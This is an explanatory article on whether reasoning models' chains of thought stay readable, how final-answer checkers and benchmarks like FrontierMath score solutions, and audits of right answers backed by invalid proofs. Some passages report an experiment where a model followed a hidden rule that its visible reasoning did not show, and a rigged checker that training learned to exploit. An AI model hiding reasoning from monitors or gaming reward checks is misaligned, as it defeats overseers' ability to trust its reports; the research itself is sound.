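The sum has no term for whether z is readable. A model can move its probability from clear chains to garbled ones without losing any reward, as long as the garbled ones lead to the right answer just as often. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training puts no upper limit on how far a model's output can drift from human language. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of written solutions does limit this drift.

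The theorem establishes only what the training permits. To find out what usually happens, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using both imitation and reinforcement learning. Other small models then tried to predict the final answer from the beginning of each trace, without the question. For Llama and Gemma, the traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. For Qwen there was practically no difference. Qwen could solve most of the problems before training, so Sullivan and Koller suggest that a model's language drifts when it has to discover new ways of solving problems. That is plausible, but the three models differ in too many other ways to settle it.

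They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so a model drifts even if its prose stays the same and it only assigns higher probability to the right answers. The proof therefore doesn't imply that the best mathematics has to be unreadable.

The best-known evidence of unreadable reasoning has partly failed to replicate. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek's R1 and some other models often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning before giving a coherent response. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with a different company hosting the model (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*). The average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28, the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20%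 to zero, and the model got more answers right. Jose accepted that a faulty setup had probably contaminated the original results.

Garbled reasoning does occur in other models. A comment on the LessWrong essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and Sullivan and Koller reproduce similar fragments from GPT-5.

Reasoning in plain English can still leave out too much. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave longer and longer portions of each trace to two much weaker models and recorded how often these reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces ranked 11th for helping the weaker models.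 Kimi K2 Thinking, which was less accurate and much wordier, ranked first. Mathematicians and small language models need different kinds of help, so the ranking may not carry over to human readers. Still, a terse trace gives any checker more gaps to fill. Developers can train models to write proofs that are easier to check.

### What outsiders can inspect

Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading closed models because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its documentation that what users see is "never the raw chain of thought". Users get a summary or, depending on a setting, no reasoning text. They also receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, which their software can't read but can send back to the model in the next turn. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, and according to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind also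 keeps raw traces private. Anyone who wants to study complete traces has to use models whose developers release them, such as GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's models.

Even the reasoning that developers publish with major results is edited. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, which two human experts produced with help from Codex, another OpenAI model, although Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with "a model's narration of its thinking process" for each result, alongside manuscripts and Lean proofs. These documents may help mathematicians understand the ideas, but they can't show whether the original reasoning was faithful, or even readable, because an editor naturally removes the dead ends, garbled passages and unexplained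 jumps that readers would need to see to judge this.

### When a valid proof is enough

To certify a theorem, a proof needs only to be valid, however it was found. The mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof had to follow the argument, but not how the model reached it, and Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way wherever it came from.

To predict how a model will do on other problems, it helps to know how it reached its answer. A solver who tries a few cases and trusts the pattern gets the Putnam problem right, but would also accept the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. Someone who sees only a polished proof of the Putnam result can't tell whether the solver has this habit. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems. Without knowing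 the reasons, one can still test a model on many new problems, but the results apply only to problems similar to those in the test.

Valid reasoning is also not enough for people supervising a model, because monitoring fails if the text leaves out what matters. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's layers of defence for AI agents. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits important information. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning is better for exposing unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones.

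Baherwani and colleagues demonstrated such an omission on a small scale. They instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. The model followed this rule in 33.5% of the cases where it applied, and in 44.5% when the numbers from 1 to 100 were inserted before the answer. Its multiplication did not get worse, and nothing in the text showed that it was checking for odd products. The researchers do not claim that a model could evade a monitor this way in a realistic setting, and the improvement largely disappeared with more complicated rules.

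## Why do training and benchmarks check only the final answer?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, sums up final-answer checking as "check the destination, skip the path". For many tasks, developers cannot easily write out good reasoning for the model to imitate, but they can tell whether its final answer is right.

### From a solution to a score

Suppose a problem asks for a probability, the answer key has 1/2, and a model's solution ends with "so the probability is 0.50". Final-answer checking takes four steps.

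1. **Extract the answer.** Developers usually tell the model to put its final answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. The program takes what is in the box, here 0.50, and ignores the rest of the solution.
2. **Normalise it.** The program removes differences in spacing and typesetting, so that equal answers look as similar as possible.
3. **Test equivalence.** Compared as text, 0.50 and 1/2 are different. Compared as numbers, they are equal. Computer algebra software can also recognise that (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are the same expression.
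4. **Score it.** A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

*Learning to Correct* (2026) uses this procedure for MATH, a popular collection of competition problems. The rules vary by dataset. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), for example, the checker for GSM8K's school word problems compares numbers. The checker for MATH compares cleaned-up LaTeX and tries a numerical comparison only if both answers are plain numbers, so it misses some equivalent forms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer matching "simple but brittle" and says modern systems often combine several kinds of comparison.

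### Why a score can be wrong

A model can score 0 on a problem without making a mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures on physics benchmarks into incorrect answers, correct answers that the grader rejected, and defective problems or reference solutions. All three also occur in mathematics.

Graders often reject correct answers over trivial differences. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a grader that accepts "4" but not "4.00". In an example from *TinyV* (2025), the answer key has (3, +∞) and the model writes (3, ∞). Other cases are harder to fix with better rules for standardizing answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) includes a problem whose ten solutions are the integers from −2 to 2 and from 10 to 14. The model found all ten but put them in two boxes, and a rule-based checker marked it wrong. In another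 case, the answer was a family of functions, f(x) = ax + b with a condition on a. The model used c and d instead of a and b and stated the condition in words.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors made by automatic answer checkers. When rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Another audit tested four configurations of widely used checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and the strictest accepted 53.8%.

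The choice of how to extract the answer can by itself shift a model's score on MATH by up to 10 percentage points, so scores from different laboratories are hard to compare unless they used the same checker. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes manual tests of several checkers before training a reasoning model. Two checkers accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than the others did, and a third sometimes stalled. Reading the answer key without first putting the stored answer in a box could also change the expression.

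Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but Gupta and Joshi mention one that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems.

Answer keys also contain errors. *KisMATH* (2025) examined disagreements between OpenAI's o3 and the key on 1,000 GSM8K problems and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a GSM8K question whose key follows the less natural of two possible readings. 107 of 134 models, including every leading reasoning model, gave the answer that fits the more natural reading.

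A score of 1 can also mislead, because the solver may have guessed, as in the Putnam problem about 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. For this reason, *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) grades the answer and the reasoning separately, and includes "solution by guess" among its categories of faulty reasoning. Better matching rules would not catch a correct guess, since the answer matches.

### How the score becomes a training signal

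In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the same score determines what the model learns. "Verifiable" means a program can compute the reward, for example by comparing an answer with a key or running code against tests. The term comes from the training recipe for the model Tülu 3, and DeepSeek's R1 made the method popular. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now rely on the method.

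Let s be a solution, a(s) the answer extracted from it and a* the answer in the key. The reward is

r(s) = 1 if a(s) matches a*, and r(s) = 0 otherwise.

Some developers use −1 instead of 0, but either way "the reward depends only on final correctness" (*F-GRPO*, 2026). The formula uses s only through a(s), so two solutions with the same final answer receive the same reward, even if their reasoning differs.

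Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found a good illustration among their training examples. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight, either too heavy or too light. How many weighings on a balance scale does it take to find it? The correct answer is 2, and here is one valid argument:

> Weigh the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3-gram coin. If they balance, the 5-gram coin is counterfeit. If not, the 5-gram coin is genuine, so weigh the 2- and 3-gram coins against it. If these balance, the 1-gram coin is counterfeit. Otherwise, if the pan with the 2-gram coin was too heavy both times or too light both times, the 2-gram coin is counterfeit. If not, the 3-gram coin is. One weighing cannot be enough, because it has only three possible results and there are four coins.

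The model's solution instead began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. If all four coins were genuine, the two sides would weigh 3 and 8 grams, and the scale would tilt to the right. The conclusions the model drew from the tilt therefore have no basis, but it still gave 2 as its final answer.

Many developers turn rewards into training updates with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each one gets an "advantage", which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

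Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the coin problem.

| Attempt | Argument | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The valid argument above | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | The invalid weighing | 2 | 1 | +1 |
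| 3 | The valid argument, with a slip in the last line | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A guess | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training reinforces the invalid weighing as much as the valid argument, and it discourages the third attempt as much as the guess. If all four attempts had ended in 2, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the problem, even if some of the arguments were bad.

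Ye and colleagues express the general problem in a formula. Let α be the probability that the model reasons validly, and let ε be the probability that invalid reasoning happens to reach the right answer. If valid reasoning always gets there, the expected reward is

α + ε(1 − α).

With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.55. Raising α to about 0.72 would increase it to 0.75, but so would keeping α at 0.5 and raising ε to 0.5, which means getting better at guessing. A higher reward therefore doesn't show which of the two improved.

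The formula also gives the best argument for the method. When ε is small, invalid reasoning seldom leads to reward, so over many problems the model gets more reward by reasoning well. How far this protects against bad reasoning depends on how often models reach right answers through invalid reasoning, which researchers can only find out by reading the solutions.

### Benchmarks built around checkable answers

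Benchmark designers look for problems with short, definite answers that a checker can compare, and mathematics competitions offered many of them. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular source of test problems, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The organisers chose this format so that they could mark thousands of papers quickly, and it also makes the answers easy for a program to check.

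FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same idea to much harder mathematics. Specialists wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. Epoch AI requires unpublished problems with answers that a program can verify, which may be whole numbers, matrices or symbolic expressions. The problems should also be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that must return its answer within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point. The prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning first, but the explanation earns no points.

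OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to one missed problem, and OpenAI calls the benchmark saturated. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. As recently as early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on this tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

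Some of the improvement may have come from repairs to the benchmark. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its grader had marked five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 wrong on a Tier 4 problem that they had solved. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also describes a public problem whose statement contained a mistake. Several models had been giving the correct answer to the problem as written. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 of the 350 problems and dropped another 12. Specialists had written and vetted these problems, so a short, definite answer does not guarantee a correct answer key.

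High scores on such problems are also hard to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025, when scores were far lower, pointed out that OpenAI's o3-mini did almost as well on the hardest of the three tiers that then existed as on the whole benchmark. The essay attributed this to problems in each tier that had turned out to need few ideas. Even when a problem draws on advanced theory, a solver can sometimes reach the answer by calculation or by trusting a plausible pattern, and that answer scores the same as one reached by a full solution.

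### What the format leaves out

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give two reasons why rewards based on answers do not carry over to proofs, each with an olympiad problem as an example. The first is that many proof problems have no final answer to check. Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad fixes positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for all sufficiently large odd n, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d. For k = 2, this is easy to see. Since

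n² = ((n − 1)/2) · 2n + n,

the digits are (n − 1)/2 and n, and both eventually exceed any fixed d. The difficulty lies in proving it for every k.

The second reason is that a correct answer may be little evidence of a correct proof. Problem 2 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all sufficiently large n. The only solution is a = b = 1, where both numbers are always 2. Trying small values turns up this pair at once. Almost all the work is in proving that there are no others, but final-answer checking gives full credit without that proof.

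Some problems have many right answers. If a problem asks for a polynomial with a certain property, two solvers can find different polynomials and both be correct, so comparing answers with a key would fail. A program can still test whether a submitted polynomial has the property. Epoch AI used this kind of check for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a program can verify that an object has the desired properties but not that no such object exists. For example, if there had been positive integers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some n greater than 2, a program could have confirmed them by arithmetic. Fermat's Last Theorem says there are none, so a solver who knows this has no object to submit for checking.

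Requiring problems that a program can check also affects which fields of mathematics a benchmark covers. The first set of open problems leaned towards combinatorics and number theory because, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the set's creators found the most such problems there. Fields where the main results are classifications, general theories or statements that something is impossible offer fewer suitable questions.

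Finally, the score doesn't measure the quality of an argument. A short proof that explains why a theorem holds, a long case-by-case calculation and a solution that nobody can follow all earn the same point. Mathematicians care about these differences because they need to understand a proof's methods to reuse them in other proofs.

### Turning a theorem into a question

Benchmark designers can turn some theorems into final-answer questions by asking for a value that depends on them. The simplest way is to hide part of the statement. "Show that x(10 − x) is never greater than 25" becomes "What is the greatest value of x(10 − x)?" The new question has a definite answer, but a solver can find it by trying x = 5 and noticing that nearby values give less. The solver no longer has to prove that no other x does better, which was the whole of the original task.

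Another way is to ask about one large case. For the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n², a designer might ask for the sum of the first trillion odd numbers. Nobody would find the answer, 10²⁴, by guessing at random, and adding the terms one by one would take a long time. But a solver can work out that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², guess that the pattern continues, and square a trillion without proving the theorem.

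Checking the final answer does catch false patterns. Suppose someone marks points on a circle and draws a straight line between every two of them. With one to five points, the greatest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The number seems to double each time, which would give 524,288 regions for 20 points. The true number is 5,036. A question about 20 points would therefore expose anyone who trusts the doubling pattern, but it can't separate a solver who has proved the right formula from one who has only guessed it.

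In both examples, a statement about infinitely many cases has turned into a question about one. FrontierMath's contributors work under the same constraint. One sample problem concerns Artin's primitive root conjecture, a famous open question about prime numbers, and another asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. Solving such a problem may take deep theory, but the program checks only a single object. Many theorems are not suited to this treatment. For example, the theorem that every continuous function on a closed interval has a greatest value guarantees that the value exists but gives no way to compute it, so a question about one particular function would test something else.

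### The case for checking only answers

Developers still use final-answer checking despite these objections, mainly because nothing else works at the same scale. The NuminaMath collection, which Ye and colleagues used for training, has nearly 860,000 problems with known answers. If an expert took ten minutes to grade a solution, grading one attempt at each problem would take about 70 years of full-time work, and training needs several attempts at each. Once developers have an answer key, a program can check the final answers without human grading.

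The results are also repeatable, since anyone who runs the same checker on the same submissions will get the same scores. Errors can be corrected afterwards. When Epoch AI found the fault in its grader in January 2026, it could re-grade the answers models had already submitted without running the models again.

A checker that compares answers by fixed rules also gives a clearer signal than one might expect from its error rates. Let ρ⁻ be the share of right answers it rejects and ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers it accepts. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong answer earns ρ⁺, so the difference is

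J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

The larger J is, the more strongly training favours right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.50.

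Models can learn a great deal from this signal. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 4.82% to 75.85%. Part of the gain may come from learning to put the answer where the checker searches for it. The model still reached 72.02% when the researchers deliberately reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so occasional errors in the checker or the answer key need not ruin the training.

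Errors that a model can learn to cause are far more harmful. In an experiment with arithmetic tasks, researchers rigged the checker to accept wrong answers if the response contained the word "python". After training, 0.6% of answers were correct, compared with 85.6% with an unrigged checker. Gupta and Joshi note that what counts as a checker's error depends on what the developer wants to reward. If the goal is valid reasoning, then every accepted answer that is right but has a flawed argument is a false positive, and a model can learn to produce these by guessing. The incentive to guess is much weaker than the incentive to write "python", because a guess is rewarded only when it is right.

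For problems that ask for a proof, developers need a different source of rewards, such as an LLM grader or Lean. Epoch AI chose Lean for a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by Erdős, because checking proofs in prose would have taken too much labour. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, in the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) and four other models solved none. The gap between this score and the model's 97.6% on Tier 4 does not measure what answer checking misses, because no human had solved the Erdős problems and each attempt had a budget of $300.

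## How often does a right answer rest on wrong reasoning?

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the reasoning is wrong because the sixes are digits, not factors. Cancelling the threes in 13/35 the same way gives 1/5, but 13/35 is nearly twice that. There are 360 fractions below 1 in which the numerator and denominator each have two nonzero digits and the numerator's second digit matches the denominator's first. Cancelling the matching digits gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

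A student who always cancels this way would fail almost any test drawn at random from the 360 fractions, but would get full marks on a test made up of those four. The share of right answers that come from invalid reasoning therefore depends on the questions as well as the solver. As before, let α be the probability that a model reasons validly, and ε the probability that invalid reasoning happens to reach the right answer. The share of right answers with invalid reasoning is then

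ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α)).

With ε = 0.1, this share is about 1% for a model that reasons validly 90% of the time, and about 66% for one that reasons validly 5% of the time. The share should therefore be highest on problems that a model can barely solve.

### Human audits from 2025

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo and colleagues measured how often right answers rest on wrong reasoning. Two open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the solutions alongside reference solutions, and different annotators reviewed each judgement over three rounds. They counted a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 49.6% of those right answers had sound reasoning.

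| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training collection | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The hardest problems had the worst results. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. Its seven evaluators, who were former national olympiad medallists or had finished or were working on a relevant doctorate, counted a solution as correct if it dealt with the whole problem and had no significant errors. On the problems with a definite answer, DeepSeek-R1 gave the right one 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was correct. Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini also gave no correct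 solutions with their right answers. The share of right answers that came with a correct solution was 12.5% for o1 and 14.3% for o3-mini.

Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate the typical failure with a problem that asks for all functions f from the real numbers to the real numbers such that

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y)

for all x and y. The model tries f(x) = kx, sees that it works, and gives it as the answer. The answer is right, but the model has not shown that there are no other functions. Here is one way to do that:

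> Setting y = 0 gives f(x²) = x f(x), so the equation becomes f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²). Hence f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. We can compute f((x + 1)²) in two ways. It equals (x + 1) f(x + 1), which is (x + 1)(f(x) + f(1)). It also equals f(x²) + f(2x) + f(1), which is x f(x) + 2f(x) + f(1). Comparing these expressions gives f(x) = x f(1).

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues tested how well eleven models write proofs. Each model made four attempts at every problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and two graders marked each attempt independently. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, and none of the other seven averaged above 2.0. By contrast, leading models were already matching top human contestants in competitions that mark only the final answer.

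That contrast is limited evidence, because USAMO problems are also harder than those in answer-only competitions. A model could do badly on them even if its reasoning on easier problems were flawless. One attempt failed in the opposite way. QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition in problem 5 but put only 2 in its answer box, apparently because its training had taught it to finish with a single boxed answer.

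In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by measuring final-answer accuracy and proof validity on the same problems. They took 112 problems from final-answer competitions, kept only solutions with the right answer, and had people grade the arguments. The 13 graders on the project had taken part in the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by only 8%, but o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%.

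### False steps and missing steps

A solution can fail an audit because it contains something false, as in the cancelled sixes, or because it leaves something out. None of these audits reports separate totals for the two kinds of failure among right answers, but their results give some clues.

In the audit by Guo and colleagues, 59 of the 88 solutions with unsound reasoning (67%) still reached the right answer. For OpenMathReasoning, the figure was 22 of 26 (85%). Badly wrong arguments should not succeed so often, so many of these solutions probably had most of the mathematics right but skipped a justification, or found the answer by a sensible but incomplete method such as trying small cases. Outright errors were probably more common on the IMO problems, where only 42% of unsound solutions reached the right answer.

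Evaluators in the study by Mahdavi and colleagues found that invented facts were the most frequent fault in four of the five models, and that proposing a method without justifying it was the second most frequent fault overall. But these counts cover all the failed solutions, including those with wrong answers and those to problems that asked for a proof.

The Open Proof Corpus is the best guide here because it asked models for full solutions and gave graders guidelines on which omissions to accept. A model that lost marks for a missing step had therefore at least been asked to include it. Two graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded, from which Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that a single grader is wrong about 5% of the time. At that rate, graders would have rejected about one in twenty of Gemini's proofs even if all of them had been valid, so much of its 8% loss could be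 grading error. The loss for o3 is too large to be mostly grading error. It may reflect bad reasoning or a habit of writing too little, but the totals don't show which.

It is also debatable whether solutions to questions that ask only for a final answer should meet the standards of a proof. AIME contestants submit a number, and strong ones sometimes rely on a pattern they have not proved because time is short. This is reasonable on such a test, and it is an error only if they claim to have proved the pattern. But when a problem asks for all functions with some property, the claim that there are no others is part of the answer, and a solution that does not address it is incomplete.

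Other questions need hardly any argument once the answer is known. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) discusses a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one matched. The researchers call this a hack because it replaces the number theory they expected with a search. But the solution is valid, because a whole number has only one factorization into primes and no other set of primes could give the same product.

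### Proofs by newer models

The models in these audits are now obsolete, and newer models are much better at writing proofs. *MathArena* (2025) introduced a project that tests models on new competitions. It reported that the leading models of mid-2025 outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the competitions it covered, but scored below 40% on the proofs of that year's IMO. A year after *Proof or Bluff?*, the same project reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that GPT-5.5 had scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. Three language models graded the proofs and people then reviewed every solution, though for the long calculations in two geometry problems they relied mostly on the faults the language models had pointed out.

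Official graders have confirmed the trend. On the 2025 Putnam competition, a system built on DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants. The graders knew a machine had written the solutions, but not which one. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron models earned 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. Language models acting as graders had accepted two of its proofs, but the official graders gave them only one point each.

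*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) applied an even stricter rule to the same IMO: a complete proof earned seven points, and a proof with any essential step unproved earned zero. Language models audited the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both agent setups that the report compares. None of the 18 runs by less advanced models solved Problem 3.

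The strongest models now do nearly as well on olympiad proofs as on final answers. The gap was still wide for others in spring 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0% on the USAMO. These contests don't measure how often a right answer on an answer-only benchmark comes with bad reasoning, because a model may reason more carefully when asked for a proof.

### Audits by language models

Ren and colleagues measured this for newer models, but used language models as the auditors. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three models decided whether each solution had replaced an essential step with a shortcut such as guessing or numerical search. The share of right answers that the panel flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an old model included for comparison. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7%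 for Claude Opus 4.8.

These figures are weaker evidence than the human audits. When subject experts labelled a sample of the solutions, the panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. These error rates do not support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that all their rates are lower bounds. The panel would flag 17% of a set that contained no shortcuts at all, and it would underestimate the true rate only where that rate was above about 30%. The false alarms must also vary with difficulty, since the panel flagged just 0.5% of solutions to easy mathematics problems. The voting rule also helps explain Gemini's low figure. Gemini was on the panel and could not judge its own work, so its solutions were flagged only if both other judges agreed, whereas two votes out of three were enough for most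 models.

A second experiment by the same team helps show whether models could have supplied the missing justification. On competition mathematics, telling models to show that their answer was necessary or unique raised the share of solutions that were both right and free of shortcuts from 51.9% to 56.2%. So in some cases the models could have given an argument but didn't. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the strictest instructions banned shortcuts and let models decline to answer. Right answers fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and models declined 27.3% of the problems. Right answers with a flagged shortcut fell from 9.4% to 2.1%, but those without one also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%. On those problems, the models mostly could not replace the shortcut with a proper derivation, and the strict instructions also kept them from answering some problems they could solve.

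Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports even higher rates for three small models, with flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of their right answers on the school word problems of GSM8K. Language models again did the scoring. They gave each step 0, 0.5 or 1, and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A ten-step solution with one completely wrong step therefore passes with 0.9, while a three-step solution with two minor flaws fails with 0.67. This makes the rates a poor measure of how many arguments were valid.

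### What a final-answer score supports

If valid reasoning always leads to the right answer and the answer key is correct, a model's final-answer score is an upper limit on how often it reasons validly. Getting from the score to the actual rate requires ε. For a score A, the earlier formula gives

α = (A − ε) / (1 − ε).

A score of 98% implies valid reasoning in about 98% of cases if ε is 0.1, and in 94% if ε is 0.67, the rate at which unsound solutions reached the right answer in the audit by Guo and colleagues. For a score of 70%, the same two values of ε give 67% and 9%. A near-perfect score is therefore fairly good evidence of sound reasoning, unless almost any argument would have reached the answer, but a middling score could reflect mostly sound reasoning or very little. Making answers hard to guess blindly does not guarantee a low ε, because ε also covers cases where a model does half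 of the mathematics and assumes that a pattern holds for the rest.

All of this applies only to the written solution, which may not show how the model reached its answer.

*Beyond Benchmarks* makes it possible to compare answer scores with other abilities of the same models.

| Model | Competition problems, final answer | USAMO 2026, proofs | Research questions, final answer | Not "proving" false statements |
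|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 58.0% | 4.5% |

The model with the best answers also wrote the best proofs, so answer scores are some guide to proof writing. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on competition answers and more than 20 points lower on proofs. The USAMO has only six problems, and the MathArena team warns against ranking models on so few, but a gap that large is unlikely to be pure chance.

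The last column comes from a test in which the team altered true statements from recent research papers to make them false, and told each model to try to prove them. A model got full credit for noticing the problem or admitting that it had no proof, and half credit for proving a corrected version without mentioning the change. A language model did the scoring, which was easy because it only had to check what each model claimed to have proved. The instruction is somewhat unfair because it suggests that the statement is true. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which correctly answered two thirds of the research questions, usually offered a proof when the statement was false.

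## How accurately do language models grade proofs?

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) needed 48 experts and more than 1,000 hours to mark about 1,300 university-level proofs. Because expert marking takes so much work, researchers often use an LLM grader, a language model asked to judge or score a proof. To learn how far to trust its grades, they compare them with the grades experts give the same proofs.

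### From a proof to a score

An LLM grader receives the problem, the proof and instructions. It may also receive a reference solution, which is a proof known to be correct, and a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points on that problem. The grader writes an analysis and ends with a verdict (correct or incorrect) or a score, usually from 0 to 7 as at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

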